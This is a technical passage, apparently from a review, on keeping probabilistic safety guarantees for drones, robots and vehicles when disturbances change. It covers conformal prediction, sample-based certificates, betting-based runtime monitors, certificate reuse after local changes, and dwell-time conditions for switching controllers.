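The share of misses is exactly 5%, and the level ends where it began. But every hit during the calm phase shrank the region a little, and with it the drone's margin. When the storm arrived and the drone needed that margin, the region was meant to cover only 71.5% of outcomes.

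A larger γ shortens the run of misses. With γ = 0.05, at most 22 misses can occur in a row, and only two if the level is at 0.05 when the storm begins. But the region then contains every possible outcome, and it takes almost 20 more steps to become finite again. A planner that has to avoid the whole region has no safe path until then.

The right-hand side of the bound is at least 1/T for any γ, so the bound never rules out a single miss, and a single miss can be a crash. Spreading the misses evenly would not make a flight safe either. If each step independently has a 5% chance of being a miss, the chance of 60 steps without one is about 5%.

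*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes average coverage as the weaker guarantee that remains when the shift may be large, sudden and unknown. Average coverage can help an engineer tune a predictor that runs for months. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues conclude that adaptive methods generally provide no probabilistic guarantee for the safety of a single flight.

### Coverage over a planning window

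A planner that looks half a second ahead needs an error bound for the whole half-second, and it learns only afterwards whether the bound held. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, deal with this delay by keeping several thresholds. If the window is ten steps long, there are ten thresholds, and each is updated at every tenth step, when the outcome of its last window is known. The update adjusts the threshold q directly:

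q ← q + η(miss − α),

where "miss" is 1 if the score exceeded q and 0 otherwise.

The score is the largest gap that built up between the measured motion and the model's prediction over any part of the window. The drone can compute it without measuring its acceleration. The proof assumes that the disturbance, which is the unmodelled acceleration, changes at a rate of at most L, so that the score also limits its size at each moment. A disturbance that peaks at size D needs at least D/L seconds to fade, so the score is at least D²/(2L) if the window is long enough. Hence D is at most √(2Lq) whenever the score is at most q. For q = 0.125 metres per second and L = 4 metres per second cubed, the disturbance never exceeds 1 metre per second squared in that window.

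Earlier online methods in control gave guarantees for only one step or instant. Here the long-run average probability that the drone stays safe throughout a window is at least 1 − α. Because this is an average over windows, all the failures can still occur during a storm. The windows also overlap, so one brief gust can cause failures in ten of them. In a 60-step storm, each threshold gets only six updates.

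The theorem also assumes that the controller can always find a safe command for the current error bound, which is least likely when a storm has just raised that bound. A sudden jump between regimes exceeds the limit L on the rate of change.

Cherenson and Panagou simulated a quadcopter that flew 9 metres between obstacles in 5 seconds while a neural network learned the effects of the wind. The error bound was meant to hold 90% of the time, and it held 98.77% of the time. With an alternative method that estimated the disturbance using an observer, the bound held 50% of the time and the quadcopter hit an obstacle. When they switched off the network's learning, the bound held 94% of the time but was too large for the quadcopter to pass through a narrow gap.

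The simulated wind varied smoothly apart from some added noise, so these flights did not test a jump between regimes. They were also too short for the theorem to give a strong guarantee. At 20 steps per second, each threshold had about nine updates, and the long-run bound for nine updates allows a miss rate of at least 21%.

### Certificates from samples of an unknown law

The sample-based certificates of Wu and colleagues cover a whole run, but they assume one fixed disturbance law. In the finite-time method, the certificate h is positive on a region of safe states and never positive outside the safe set. For every sampled disturbance, h may shrink by at most a fixed factor per step, so none of the sampled disturbances can push the system out of the region. If h is linear in its m adjustable coefficients, the required number of samples is

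M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m).

With confidence 1 − δ, a new disturbance from the same distribution then keeps the system in the region with probability at least 1 − ε, whichever state in the region it starts from. The probability that the system stays there for k steps is at least (1 − ε)^k.

For a polynomial of degree 4 in two variables, which has 15 coefficients, the formula requires about 4,400 samples at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. In one example, Wu and colleagues obtained a bound of 95% for five steps, and the certified region filled 65% of the safe set, compared with 45% for a worst-case method. With the same ε, the bound falls to 37% for 100 steps, and raising it to 99% takes about 440,000 samples.

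The examples are all polynomial systems. A second version of the method, which averages over the samples, could in theory use a neural certificate with bounded weights, but in general this version covers only one step.

### When safety can last forever

The infinite-time method avoids this decay by using a robust invariant set, which no permitted disturbance can push the system out of. Wu and colleagues prove that some initial state has a positive probability of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a nonempty robust invariant set. This result holds when the dynamics are continuous, the safe set and the set D of possible disturbances are closed and bounded, and the disturbances are drawn independently from a single distribution. The distribution must also have full support, meaning that it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood in D.

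One direction is immediate. The other takes four steps:

1. Let V(x) be the probability of staying safe forever from x. Continuity ensures that V has a largest value on the safe set, and by assumption it is positive.
2. From a state where V is largest, V(x) is the average of V over the possible next states. None of these has a larger value, so with probability 1 they all have the same value.
3. The states where V is largest therefore form a set S that the system never leaves, with probability 1.
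4. If some disturbance in D could push the system out of S, all sufficiently similar disturbances would do the same. Full support gives them positive probability, which contradicts step 3. So S is robustly invariant.

For the lane vehicle, which halves its offset at each step and must stay within a metre of the centre, the largest possible gust determines whether an invariant set exists. If gusts never exceed 40 centimetres, a vehicle that starts a step in the lane ends it at most 50 + 40 = 90 centimetres from the centre, so the whole lane is invariant. If gusts can reach 60 centimetres, three of the strongest in the same direction take the vehicle from the centre to 105 centimetres. No invariant set exists in that case, and the vehicle eventually leaves the lane with probability 1, however rare such gusts are. That may take longer than the vehicle will operate, so a finite-time bound can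 still be useful.

When an invariant set exists, Wu and colleagues use the samples to certify that the system reaches it within K steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^K. In one example, the safe set is a disc of radius 1, and each step multiplies the state by 0.5 + (0.4 + s²)d, where s is the distance from the centre and d is a disturbance between −1 and 1. The multiplier never exceeds 1 when s² ≤ 0.1, so the smaller disc defined by that condition is invariant, and it fills 10% of the safe set. With ε = 0.03, they used the samples to extend the certified region to 87% of the safe set, with probability bounds of 97%, 86% and 63% for K = 1, 5 and 15.

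### When the law changes but its support does not

In this example, the sampled disturbances have a standard deviation of only about 0.07, although D extends from −1 to 1. If a new regime spreads d evenly over the same interval, D is unchanged, so the inner disc is still safe forever. This holds even if the distribution changes at every step or the disturbances depend on one another.

The bound for reaching the disc does not hold after the change of regime. A state at distance 0.89 from the centre moves to about half that distance in one step under the old law, but has a 24% probability of leaving the safe set at the next step under the new one. The original samples contain almost no information about such large disturbances.

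The bound can be loosened to cover a limited change in the disturbance law, as in conformal prediction. If the new law is within total variation r of the sampled one, each step fails with probability at most ε + r, and the bound becomes (1 − ε − r)^K. For K = 5, ε = 0.03 and r = 0.05, it falls from 86% to 66%. The law matters only until the system reaches the invariant set, so the bound falls least for states that reach it quickly.

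When the disturbance law keeps changing, an invariant set still guarantees safety, but the vehicle can have a positive chance of staying safe forever without one. Suppose the lane vehicle starts at the centre and faces independent gusts of up to 60 centimetres, and the probability of a gust above 50 centimetres at step t is 1/(t + 1)². With probability 1/2, no gust above 50 centimetres ever comes and the vehicle stays in its lane forever, even though no invariant set exists and the law at every step can have full support. This can happen only because the dangerous gusts become increasingly rare. If the weather instead switches among finitely many regimes, each with independent gusts and full support, the vehicle again eventually leaves the lane with probability 1.

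## Can a running system detect that its certificate no longer holds?

The expected-decrease condition limits the average change in the certificate's value, but a running system produces only one outcome per step. In a system without randomness, where the value must fall at every step, a single rise shows that the condition has failed. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) uses this fact to monitor neural controllers. The monitor in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) also verifies the certificate during operation over a region the system may soon enter.

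In a random system, the value of even a valid certificate sometimes rises. For the robot described earlier, the certificate is the distance to its goal. On flat ground, where this certificate is valid, the robot slips back on a quarter of its steps, and each slip raises the value. Ten slips in 40 steps are normal but 20 would be suspicious, so a monitor has to use data from many steps.

A running system can't rely on repeating an ordinary significance test after every step, because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a standard test with a false-alarm rate of 10%. When they recomputed it as data arrived, the rate quickly exceeded 10%. Correcting for the number of tests kept the rate within 10% but made the test much less able to detect real shifts.

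### A bet against the certificate

Giacobbe and colleagues use a betting test to detect when a certificate no longer holds. Their monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets at each step that the certificate's value will rise by more than the proof permits. While the certificate's condition holds, these bets earn nothing on average, so a large gain is evidence that the condition has failed.

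Let f be the certificate and l(x) the largest expected change permitted at state x. For a barrier certificate l is the allowance c, and for the robot it is −0.005. Each step of the monitor has four parts:

1. Using only past observations, the monitor chooses a stake λ(t) between 0 and 1.
2. It observes the next state and computes the score W(t) = [f(x(t+1)) − f(x(t)) − l(x(t))] / B(t). The number B(t), fixed before the observation, is large enough that the score is never below −1.
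3. It updates its wealth: M(t+1) = M(t) · (1 + λ(t)W(t)), with M(0) = 1.
4. It raises an alarm if the wealth has reached 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05.

If the certificate's condition holds, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ:

1. The wealth is never negative, because the stake is at most 1 and the score at least −1.
2. Given the past, the expected score is at most 0. The stake depends only on the past, so the expected value of M(t+1) is M(t) times a factor of at most 1.
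3. The wealth is thus a nonnegative quantity that starts at 1 and never rises on average. By Ville's inequality, it ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ.

If the monitor stops betting once its wealth reaches 1/δ, its average wealth across runs is still at most 1. Every run with an alarm ends with wealth of at least 1/δ, so at most a share δ of runs can have one, which is Ville's inequality. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) recount in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that Ville called this the theorem of gamblers' ruin.

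The proof uses only the expected score given the past, so the disturbances don't need to be independent. It also holds for any rule that chooses stakes from past data. If the condition fails partway through a run, the probability of an alarm before that point is still at most δ.

The limit applies to one uninterrupted run. A drone that restarts its monitor for every mission may raise a false alarm in one mission out of 20. To limit false alarms over many missions, *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* suggests dividing δ among them, which slows detection. The paper also reports a test of a similar betting monitor on a valid certificate, with δ = 0.05 and 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states. Even from the worst starting state, the monitor raised an alarm in only 0.9% of runs.

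### The robot on the hill

Between positions 7 and 3, a hill raises the robot's slip probability to

p(x) = 1/4 + a(1 − |x − 5|/2),

where a is the steepness. Elsewhere p is 1/4. A forward step changes the certificate by −0.01 and a slip changes it by +0.01. Subtracting the permitted change of −0.005 and dividing by B = 0.02 gives a score of −1/4 for a forward step and 3/4 for a slip.

The mean score is therefore (3/4)p − (1/4)(1 − p) = p − 1/4. It is zero on flat ground and positive between 3 and 7, exactly where the decrease condition fails. With a stake of one half, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. These factors average exactly 1 on flat ground and 1.031 at the steepest point of the gentlest hill tested, where a = 0.0625.

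If the slip probability were known and stayed at that level, the best stake would be one third, and the wealth would take about 300 steps to reach 20. With a = 0.25, the steepest hill tested, the wealth would reach 20 in about 22 steps with a stake of 1. The robot needs about 920 steps to cross the gentlest hill, and once it is back on flat ground, no new evidence accumulates on average.

Computing these scores requires knowing how far the robot moves in one step. If we knew only that the distance can't fall below zero and that the permitted change is never positive, Giacobbe and colleagues' general recipe would replace the permitted change by zero and B by the current distance. On the gentlest hill the distance still falls on average, so the mean score would be negative and would give no grounds for an alarm.

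### Which past scores should set the stake?

In practice, the slip probability is unknown, so the monitor has to estimate a good stake from past scores. One of Giacobbe and colleagues' rules sets the stake to the value that would have produced the greatest growth in log wealth on those scores. If the scores' average is zero or negative, the stake is zero.

Giving every past score the same weight can hide a violation. In one simulation, the mean score is −0.02 for the first 8,192 steps, then temporarily rises to 0.05. The overall average becomes positive only about 3,280 steps after the change. If the violation lasts 4,096 steps, the monitor typically starts betting when four fifths of it is over. Giving recent scores more weight removes most of this delay.

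Other violations are local. In another example, the system circles through a troublesome sector, where it spends 64 of every 4,096 steps. The mean score is 0.10 inside the sector and −0.02 outside it, so the overall average is about −0.018 however long the system runs. Looking only at recent scores doesn't help much either, because almost all of them come from outside the sector. Weighting scores by how close their states were to the present state lets the monitor use scores from earlier visits to the sector.

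The right time span or distance is unknown, so the monitor divides its money among several accounts with different settings. It also keeps some in reserve and opens new accounts at regular intervals, since older accounts may have lost money before the violation began. These steps do not change the limit on false alarms.

The table gives the median number of observations until an alarm in simulations with 50 runs each. "None" means that fewer than half the runs raised an alarm.

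| Violation | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 2,126 | 2,183 | 3,351 |
| Delayed | 3,204 | 668 | 2,141 |
| Temporary | None | 914 | None |
| Recurring in one place | None | 1,102 | 571 |

Equal weights work best when the violation never changes, because every past score is then relevant. On the hill, equal weights took 588 observations, while the best single settings for giving more weight to recent scores and to nearby states took 441 and 447, respectively.

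### Buildings, tanks and neural controllers

Giacobbe and colleagues also tested the monitors on three simulated control systems and on neural controllers, always with δ = 0.05. The control systems were a heated building, a pair of tanks with unexpected bursts of inflow, and a point mass under a linear controller. The exact expected scores are known for these systems, so it is clear when the condition fails. Each entry shows how many of 50 runs raised an alarm, with the median delay in brackets if at least half of them did.

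| Change | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building: heating 8% weaker | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building: heating 12% weaker | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks: bursts at 35% of steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks: bursts at 45% of steps | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Point mass: feedback 5% weaker | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Point mass: feedback 20% weaker | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

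With heating 8% weaker, the condition still holds at most steps, and the average score over a run is −0.029. A monitor that doesn't distinguish between temperatures therefore reports that the certificate holds with a margin. For the point mass, the condition fails at every step, so looking at nearby states doesn't help. With feedback 5% weaker, the mean score is only about 0.01, and most runs ended after 32,768 observations without an alarm.

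The neural tests used the 16 pairs of controller and certificate described earlier, with three strengths of disturbance for each.

| Tests | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated violations | 62.2% | 77.0% | 79.6% |
| Control systems | 29.7% | 28.2% | 83.8% |
| Neural controllers | 10.7% | 10.8% | 43.1% |

The neural row counts alarms from a monitor that checked only that the certificate did not rise on average. Requiring the certificate to fall by a small amount per step raised the alarm rate to between 72% and 81%, but the increase comes from applying a stricter test to the same runs, not from a better monitor. These certificates have no proof for the slowed systems, so it is impossible to tell which alarms were correct.

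Even when the monitors raised alarms, the delays were long. In one pendulum test with random torques, the median delay was about 3,700 to 4,800 observations when the monitors gave nearby states the most weight, and about 11,700 to 14,000 otherwise. These systems had been slowed to a twentieth of their normal average movement per step. At normal speed, a controller might reach its target or fail before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

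### How long detection takes

Giacobbe and colleagues prove a bound on the delay. Suppose that during a violation the expected score, given the past, is always at least ε and no score exceeds 1. Let ρ be the money in an account with constant stake ε/2 when the violation begins. The monitor then raises an alarm within N observations with probability at least 1 − γ if

N ≥ (8/ε²) · ln(1/(δργ)).

The ε² appears because, with a stake of ε/2, log wealth grows by at least ε²/4 per step on average. A violation half as strong therefore takes four times as long to detect. With δ = γ = 0.05 and the full starting capital, ρ = 1, the logarithm is about 6.

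| Mean score | Observations | At 50 per second | At 20 per second | At one per 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 19,000 | 6.4 minutes | 16 minutes | 266 days |
| 0.2 | about 1,200 | 24 seconds | 1 minute | 17 days |

A drone that acts 50 times a second could detect the weaker violation during a ten-minute squall. The air-traffic model has 20-minute steps, so a three-hour storm provides only nine observations. The whole mission in the running example of calm and storm has only 100 steps.

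Dividing the money makes the guaranteed delay longer. In the control and neural tests, the first set of accounts received half the money, and the monitor split that half among five settings when it used recent scores or nearby states. With ρ = 1/10, the weaker violation needs about 26,500 observations. Less money also remains for detecting later violations. A set opened at observation 25,600 receives about one ten-thousandth of the money, so on its own it needs roughly four times as much log growth to reach the threshold as it would with the full amount.

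However, the bound is conservative. For the point mass with feedback 20% weaker, the typical mean score of 0.038 would give a bound of about 33,000 observations, but half the runs raised an alarm within 1,349 to 2,264 observations. Part of the gap arises because the bound covers 95% of runs instead of half.

Violent changes can also produce scores far above 1. For the lane vehicle with V = x² and a calm allowance of 0.0005, a 14-centimetre gust at the centre of the lane scores about 38, which is enough for an immediate alarm if the stake is one half. But a monitor that sets its stake from calm scores may have a stake of zero when the gust arrives.

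A fault can cause harm before a monitor has enough evidence to detect it. In the robot-arm experiment from *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, some faults pushed the arm out of its workspace within 35 to 39 steps, which is less than two seconds at 20 steps per second, and the monitor often had too little evidence by then. In other runs the alarm came early enough. For example, one arm that would have left the workspace at step 206 stopped after an alarm at step 154.

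The researchers tried three alarm thresholds, each with an automatic stop. The lowest allows earlier alarms but weakens the limit on false ones.

| Wealth needed for an alarm | Limit on false alarms | Faulty runs that left the workspace |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 46.1% |
| 3.7 at first, rising to 10 | 27% | 10.6% |
| 10 throughout | 10% | 22.2% |
| About 550 at first, falling to 10 | 10% | 36.1% |

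None of the 30 runs without a fault raised an alarm at any of these thresholds. The paper also proves that no threshold fixed in advance can be below 1/δ and still guarantee the false-alarm limit δ for every betting process. An engineer who lowers the threshold to get earlier alarms therefore has to accept a weaker guarantee against false ones.

### What silence and an alarm mean

The absence of an alarm does not confirm that the certificate holds. When bursts occurred at 35% of steps, the tank condition failed at about one in 18 steps of a typical run, yet none of the 50 runs raised an alarm. The monitor also provides no information about states the system hasn't visited. Ramdas and colleagues contrast betting tests, which can only reject the hypothesis or continue, with Abraham Wald's older sequential tests, which could also end by accepting it.

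An alarm is evidence that the expected-decrease condition has failed somewhere along the run, but it doesn't show how dangerous the failure is. In the experiment described earlier, nearly half the runs raised an alarm, although none became unsafe. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause, which matters because a worn motor and a storm require different responses. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) runs several betting tests at once to narrow down the cause. *WATCH* (2025) adapts to mild shifts and raises an alarm only for severe ones, which it also helps to diagnose.

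Stopping is not always a safe response either. The robot arm can lock its joints, but a drone can't safely stop its motors in mid-air. Stopping also didn't help the arm complete its task, which succeeded in 5.6% of the faulty runs with the stop and 6.7% without it. Giacobbe and colleagues leave automatic responses to future work. Whether any of the old certificate remains usable after an alarm is a separate question.

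### Testing the disturbances directly

If the system can measure its disturbances, a monitor can test, without using the certificate, whether their distribution has changed. When both the old and new distributions are known, the optimal bet is the likelihood ratio, the density of the observed gust under the new distribution divided by its density under the old one. Ramdas and colleagues explain that no other bet makes log wealth grow faster on average under the new distribution. The regime filter uses the same ratio.

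Such a test often needs only one or two gusts to detect a storm that triples the standard deviation of normally distributed gusts. Each storm gust adds 2.9 to the log wealth on average, and an alarm set at a wealth of 20 requires a log wealth of 3.0. If the standard deviation rises by only 50%, the test needs about 14 gusts.

But a change in the law may be harmless. If the wind drops, a test for any change should eventually raise an alarm, even though the lane vehicle's certificate has more slack than before. Podkopaev and Ramdas found the same problem with image classifiers. Of three levels of simulated fog, only the heaviest consistently caused a significant loss of performance, so an alarm for lighter fog would have been unnecessary. Their monitor therefore raises an alarm only when the error rate has risen by more than a chosen tolerance.

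*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses betting to test a similar condition, that the expected loss at each step stays within a limit. The certificate monitor has the same form, and its loss is an excessive rise in the certificate. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), such tests detect a change sooner on average when it is more harmful. Testing for harm thus avoids many needless alarms but may leave a small loss of safety undetected for a long time.

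Tests for a change at an unknown time also need a different measure of false alarms, the average time until one occurs. One classical method starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any of them does. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a result by Gary Lorden that this method's average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps. For δ = 0.05, that guarantees only 20 steps. To guarantee an average of one day before a false alarm at 50 steps per second, each test needs a threshold of 4.3 million. The logarithm of the test statistic must then grow about five times as much as it would to reach a threshold of 20.

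The alternative is to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, as the certificate monitor does. *E-detectors* (2022) notes that the detection delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time at which the change occurs. A drone in continuous service for months would therefore detect a new storm regime more slowly than one that has just taken off.

Most of these tests check for a change in the disturbances or in the resulting loss, but a certificate for a Markov jump system can also fail because storms begin more often. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, include changes in transition matrices as an example, and their method requires neither the old nor the new matrix. Detection is slow because switches are rare. If the probability of a storm beginning doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 per calm step, even a test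 given both probabilities needs about 770 calm steps to reach a wealth of 20, and about 15 storms will have begun by then.

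## What can be kept of a guarantee after a known change?

Recertifying a neural controller can take many minutes, even for a simple robot. If a change affects only a known part of the state space, an engineer can often keep much of the old guarantee without retraining or re-verifying. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) calculates how much of the guarantee remains.

They start from a reach-avoid certificate V for a success probability ρ. As before, V has to fall on average only at states outside the target where it is below 1/(1−ρ). Suppose the dynamics may have changed in any way at all within a known set of states outside the target, but nowhere else. Let m be the lowest value of V on that set (strictly, the infimum). If m is at least 1, V still proves the success probability

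ρ′ = min(ρ, 1 − 1/m).

The proof checks the three conditions for a reach-avoid certificate with ρ′ in place of ρ:

1. V is still at most 1 at the initial states, because neither V nor these states have changed.
2. V is at least 1/(1−ρ) at the unsafe states, and 1/(1−ρ′) is no larger.
3. In the changed set, V is at least m, which is at least 1/(1−ρ′), so the conditions require no decrease there. At every other state, the expected decrease looks only one step ahead and uses only the dynamics at the present state, so it still holds, even if the next state lies in the changed set.

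Conversely, V can't prove a threshold above ρ′ that holds for every possible change. For example, the change might make the robot shut down and stay wherever it enters the set. V then doesn't fall at those states, so it can prove a threshold only if its value is at least 1/(1 − threshold) at all of them. The threshold therefore can't exceed 1 − 1/m, and if m is below 1, V proves nothing. Another certificate might prove more.

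In effect, the proof treats entering the changed set as a failure, so it also holds when conditions inside the set keep changing or react to the robot.

### A puddle in the warehouse

Lutz and colleagues describe a robot in a warehouse with nine rooms, numbered 0 to 8 in a three-by-three grid. One neural policy takes it from room 4 to room 5 without hitting a wall, with a certified probability of 0.88. Then someone spills water in room 2, which is next to room 5. A guarantee of 0.88 requires a certificate value of at least about 8.3, but the lowest value in room 2 is about 3.3, so the guarantee drops to 0.70. To find a safe lower bound on this lowest value, their program applies interval bounds to small boxes covering the room.

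For longer trips the robot runs several policies in sequence, a method that Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) developed in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*. Each policy's target region is the next one's start region, so the success probabilities multiply. The original route from room 0 to room 8 passes through room 2, and the spill reduces its guarantee to zero. A shortest-path search over the updated probabilities finds a new route through rooms 3, 4 and 7 without retraining any network. The new route's guarantee is 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.75 × 0.62, which is at least 0.33.

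Lutz and colleagues tested the method on 63 tasks, combining nine trips between neighbouring rooms with seven choices of the changed room. They compared it with three ways of using Badings and colleagues' verifier, which treated the changed room as unsafe.

| Method | Average time (seconds) | Average guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|
| VeRecycle | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Verifying VeRecycle's answer | 9.2 | 0.59 |
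| Refining the old certificate | 192 | 0.62 |
| Training a new certificate | 919 | 0.51 |

VeRecycle was about 2,800 times faster than training a new certificate and gave a better guarantee on average. A perfect search from scratch would do at least as well as the old certificate, so the new certificates' lower average of 0.51 reflects the difficulty of training. Refining the old certificate did slightly better than VeRecycle because the original training had stopped once the certificates proved the original task, which left most of them lower than they needed to be in some rooms.

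These low values matter more for whole routes. When the changed room was next to the final target, VeRecycle guaranteed an average probability of 0.24, compared with 0.40 after refinement. When the change was in another room, the averages were 0.44 and 0.42. The benchmark is also easy, because its state is a two-dimensional position and the noise in each coordinate is at most a twentieth of the robot's largest step.

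If too little of the guarantee remains, an engineer can repair the certificate near the change. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this when new obstacles appear. The method keeps the old certificate and policy elsewhere, and first repairs only the certificate near the obstacle. If that fails, it adjusts the policy too, and finally it retrains locally. Where retraining succeeds, the method is 17.3 times faster on average.

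### Why a storm leaves nothing to reclaim

Unlike a puddle, which changes the dynamics at a few states, a storm changes them everywhere, including at the initial states. V is at most 1 there, so m is at most 1 and the formula gives a guarantee of zero or none at all. A small change can weaken the guarantee just as much if it lies across the usual route, because V is low along that route.

A change during a run can leave more of the guarantee intact. If V has the value v at the robot's present state, Ville's inequality limits the probability of later failure to the larger of v/m and v(1−ρ). With m = 3.3 and v = 0.5, that limit is about 0.15. But the engineer has to know where the dynamics changed, and a monitor's alarm doesn't show that.

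The states in the formula can be speeds as well as places. Lutz and colleagues mention random effects that occur only within a certain range of speeds. If a storm disturbed a drone only when it flew faster than 10 metres per second, and V were high at those speeds, a slow flight could keep much of its guarantee. If the storm disturbed the drone at every speed, the drone would need a certificate made for storm conditions.

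### Two safe controllers can be unsafe together

An engineer who expects a drone to face storms can certify one controller for calm air and another for storms, then have the drone switch between them when the weather changes. The two certificates alone do not make the switching safe.

Let a be a drone's sideways offset and b its tilt, in units in which the drone is unsafe once either reaches 10 in size. Leave random gusts aside. The calm controller removes the offset but leaves a tilt, and the storm controller levels the drone but lets it slide:

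- calm: (a, b) becomes (0, 2a);
- storm: (a, b) becomes (2b, 0).

Under either controller alone, the drone reaches (0, 0) within two steps, and if a and b start at 1 or below, neither ever exceeds 2. But if the weather changes at every step, a drone that starts at (1, 0) moves to (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and then (16, 0), where it fails at the fourth step.

The following certificates show what goes wrong:

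V_calm = max(4|a|, |b|)/10 and V_storm = max(|a|, 4|b|)/10.

V_calm and V_storm are each at least 1 at the unsafe states, and each at least halves at every step under its own controller. But at (0, 2), V_calm is 0.2 and V_storm is 0.8. The calm controller has left the drone in a state that is harmless under its own control but dangerous under the storm controller that takes over. No common certificate could help here, because the drone does fail.

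### The handover condition

If the drone switches to controller j at state x and keeps it for T steps, it fails during that stay with probability at most

V_j(x) + c_j T,

where c_j is the allowance of the new certificate. The old certificate no longer matters. The handover condition is therefore V_j(x) ≤ b_j, where b_j is the starting value that the engineer assumed for controller j.

If the condition holds at every switch, the failure probabilities of successive stays add up. Suppose that b is 0.02 for both controllers, that the allowance is 0.0005 in calm air and 0.002 under the storm controller, and that a mission has 40 calm steps, 20 stormy ones and another 40 calm ones. The bound is

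(0.02 + 0.02) + (0.02 + 0.04) + (0.02 + 0.02) = 0.14.

The stays in each regime need not be independent, because each bound holds from every permitted starting state, whatever happened before. If a handover reaches a permitted starting state only with probability 0.99, the engineer adds 0.01 to the bound on the total failure probability.

Žikelić and colleagues satisfy the condition by design, since their robot changes policy only when it reaches the next policy's start region. They also prove a tighter bound for each policy, which matters because small failure probabilities add up over a long chain of policies. If V must climb from 1 to 100 before the robot can fail, but falls by at least 0.5 per step on average, then the average fall is at least 0.5% of V's value, since V is at most 100 during the climb. If the climb takes at least 50 steps, the bound on the failure probability shrinks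 from 1% to 0.01 × 0.995⁵⁰, or about 0.8%.

However, the policies all assume the same disturbance law, and the robot decides when to switch between them. A storm can arrive before the drone has reached a state suitable for switching.

### How a minimum stay supplies the condition

A certificate with a fixed allowance can't ensure a safe switch to the next regime. In the example above, its average value after 40 calm steps may be as high as 0.04, twice the permitted starting value. If the certificate's value instead shrinks by a fixed proportion at each step, staying in one regime long enough brings it down to the permitted starting value before the next switch. This minimum stay is called the dwell time.

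Suppose that under each controller

E[V_i(next state)] ≤ κ V_i(x) + ψ,

and that V_j is never more than μ times V_i at the same state. A stay of k steps multiplies the old value by κ^k, apart from the noise term ψ, and the switch multiplies it by at most μ. The old value therefore doesn't grow from one stay to the next if μκ^k ≤ 1, that is, if

k ≥ ln μ / ln(1/κ).

In the offset-and-tilt example, μ = 4 and κ = 1/2, so two steps are enough. Either controller does bring the drone to (0, 0) in two steps.

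Let μ = 4, κ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.0001, with a starting value of at most 0.02. With stays of five steps, the bound on the certificate more than doubles from one switch to the next. With stays of at least 15 steps, the average value under the next certificate is below 0.02 at each switch, which is enough for the proof. A mission of 100 steps has at most seven such stays, so the failure probability is at most 7 × 0.02 + 100 × 0.0001 = 0.15.

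*Compositional Construction of Control Barrier Certificates for Large-Scale Stochastic Switched Systems* (Nejati, Soudjani and Zamani, 2020) avoids adding the starting value to the bound again at every switch. It multiplies the certificate by a weight that grows during each stay and returns to 1 at the switch. In the example, the weight can grow from 1 to 4 over a stay of 15 steps, because it grows more slowly than V shrinks. Its drop back to 1 at the switch cancels the possible fourfold jump in V. The weighted certificate rises by at most 4 × 0.0001 per step on average, so the bound for 100 steps is 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06, however many switches occur.

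Nejati and colleagues apply their theorem to a network of 500 subsystems with two regimes. Each regime is stable alone, but when the regimes alternate at every step, the deviations in a single subsystem grow by about 8% every two steps. They report that if the network stays in each regime for at least three steps, it remains safe over 100 steps with a probability of at least 86%. Their published numbers do not support this figure. In the first regime, a subsystem at the origin moves on average to (−0.9, 0.5), where its certificate is about 0.2, but their condition permits an expected value of only about 0.000005. The error is in the example and does not affect the theorem.

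Minimum stays are easy to enforce when the controller chooses the switching times, as in that paper, but weather regimes have no guaranteed minimum length. For example, if storms end with probability 0.05 per step, about half last fewer than 15 steps.

### Fallback controllers

The drone's safety guarantee doesn't have to depend on how long storms last if one of its controllers is certified in both regimes. The drone switches to this fallback controller as soon as a storm begins and keeps using it for a minimum time, even if calm returns earlier. No other period needs a minimum length, but this one must be long enough to offset the effects of two switches.

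With the same numbers, 28 steps are enough if the fallback's certificate shrinks by a factor of 0.9 in both regimes. The weight is then 4 under the calm controller and grows from 1 to 16 under the fallback. A mission of 100 steps that starts under the calm controller fails with probability at most 4 × 0.02 + 100 × 16 × 0.0001 = 0.24. This bound is weaker than 0.06, but it allows calm spells of any length. The calculation assumes that the drone recognises each storm at once.

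The Simplex architecture uses a similar rule to protect a system from an unverified controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a delivery robot that a learned controller steers along a pavement 2 metres wide. A simpler controller takes over if the predicted next state lies outside the region from which it can keep the robot within a metre of its path. The learned controller can regain control only after a minimum time. It needs no certificate, but the region has to be correct for current conditions. Ice can shrink that region, and checking a single predicted state leaves no margin for random gusts.

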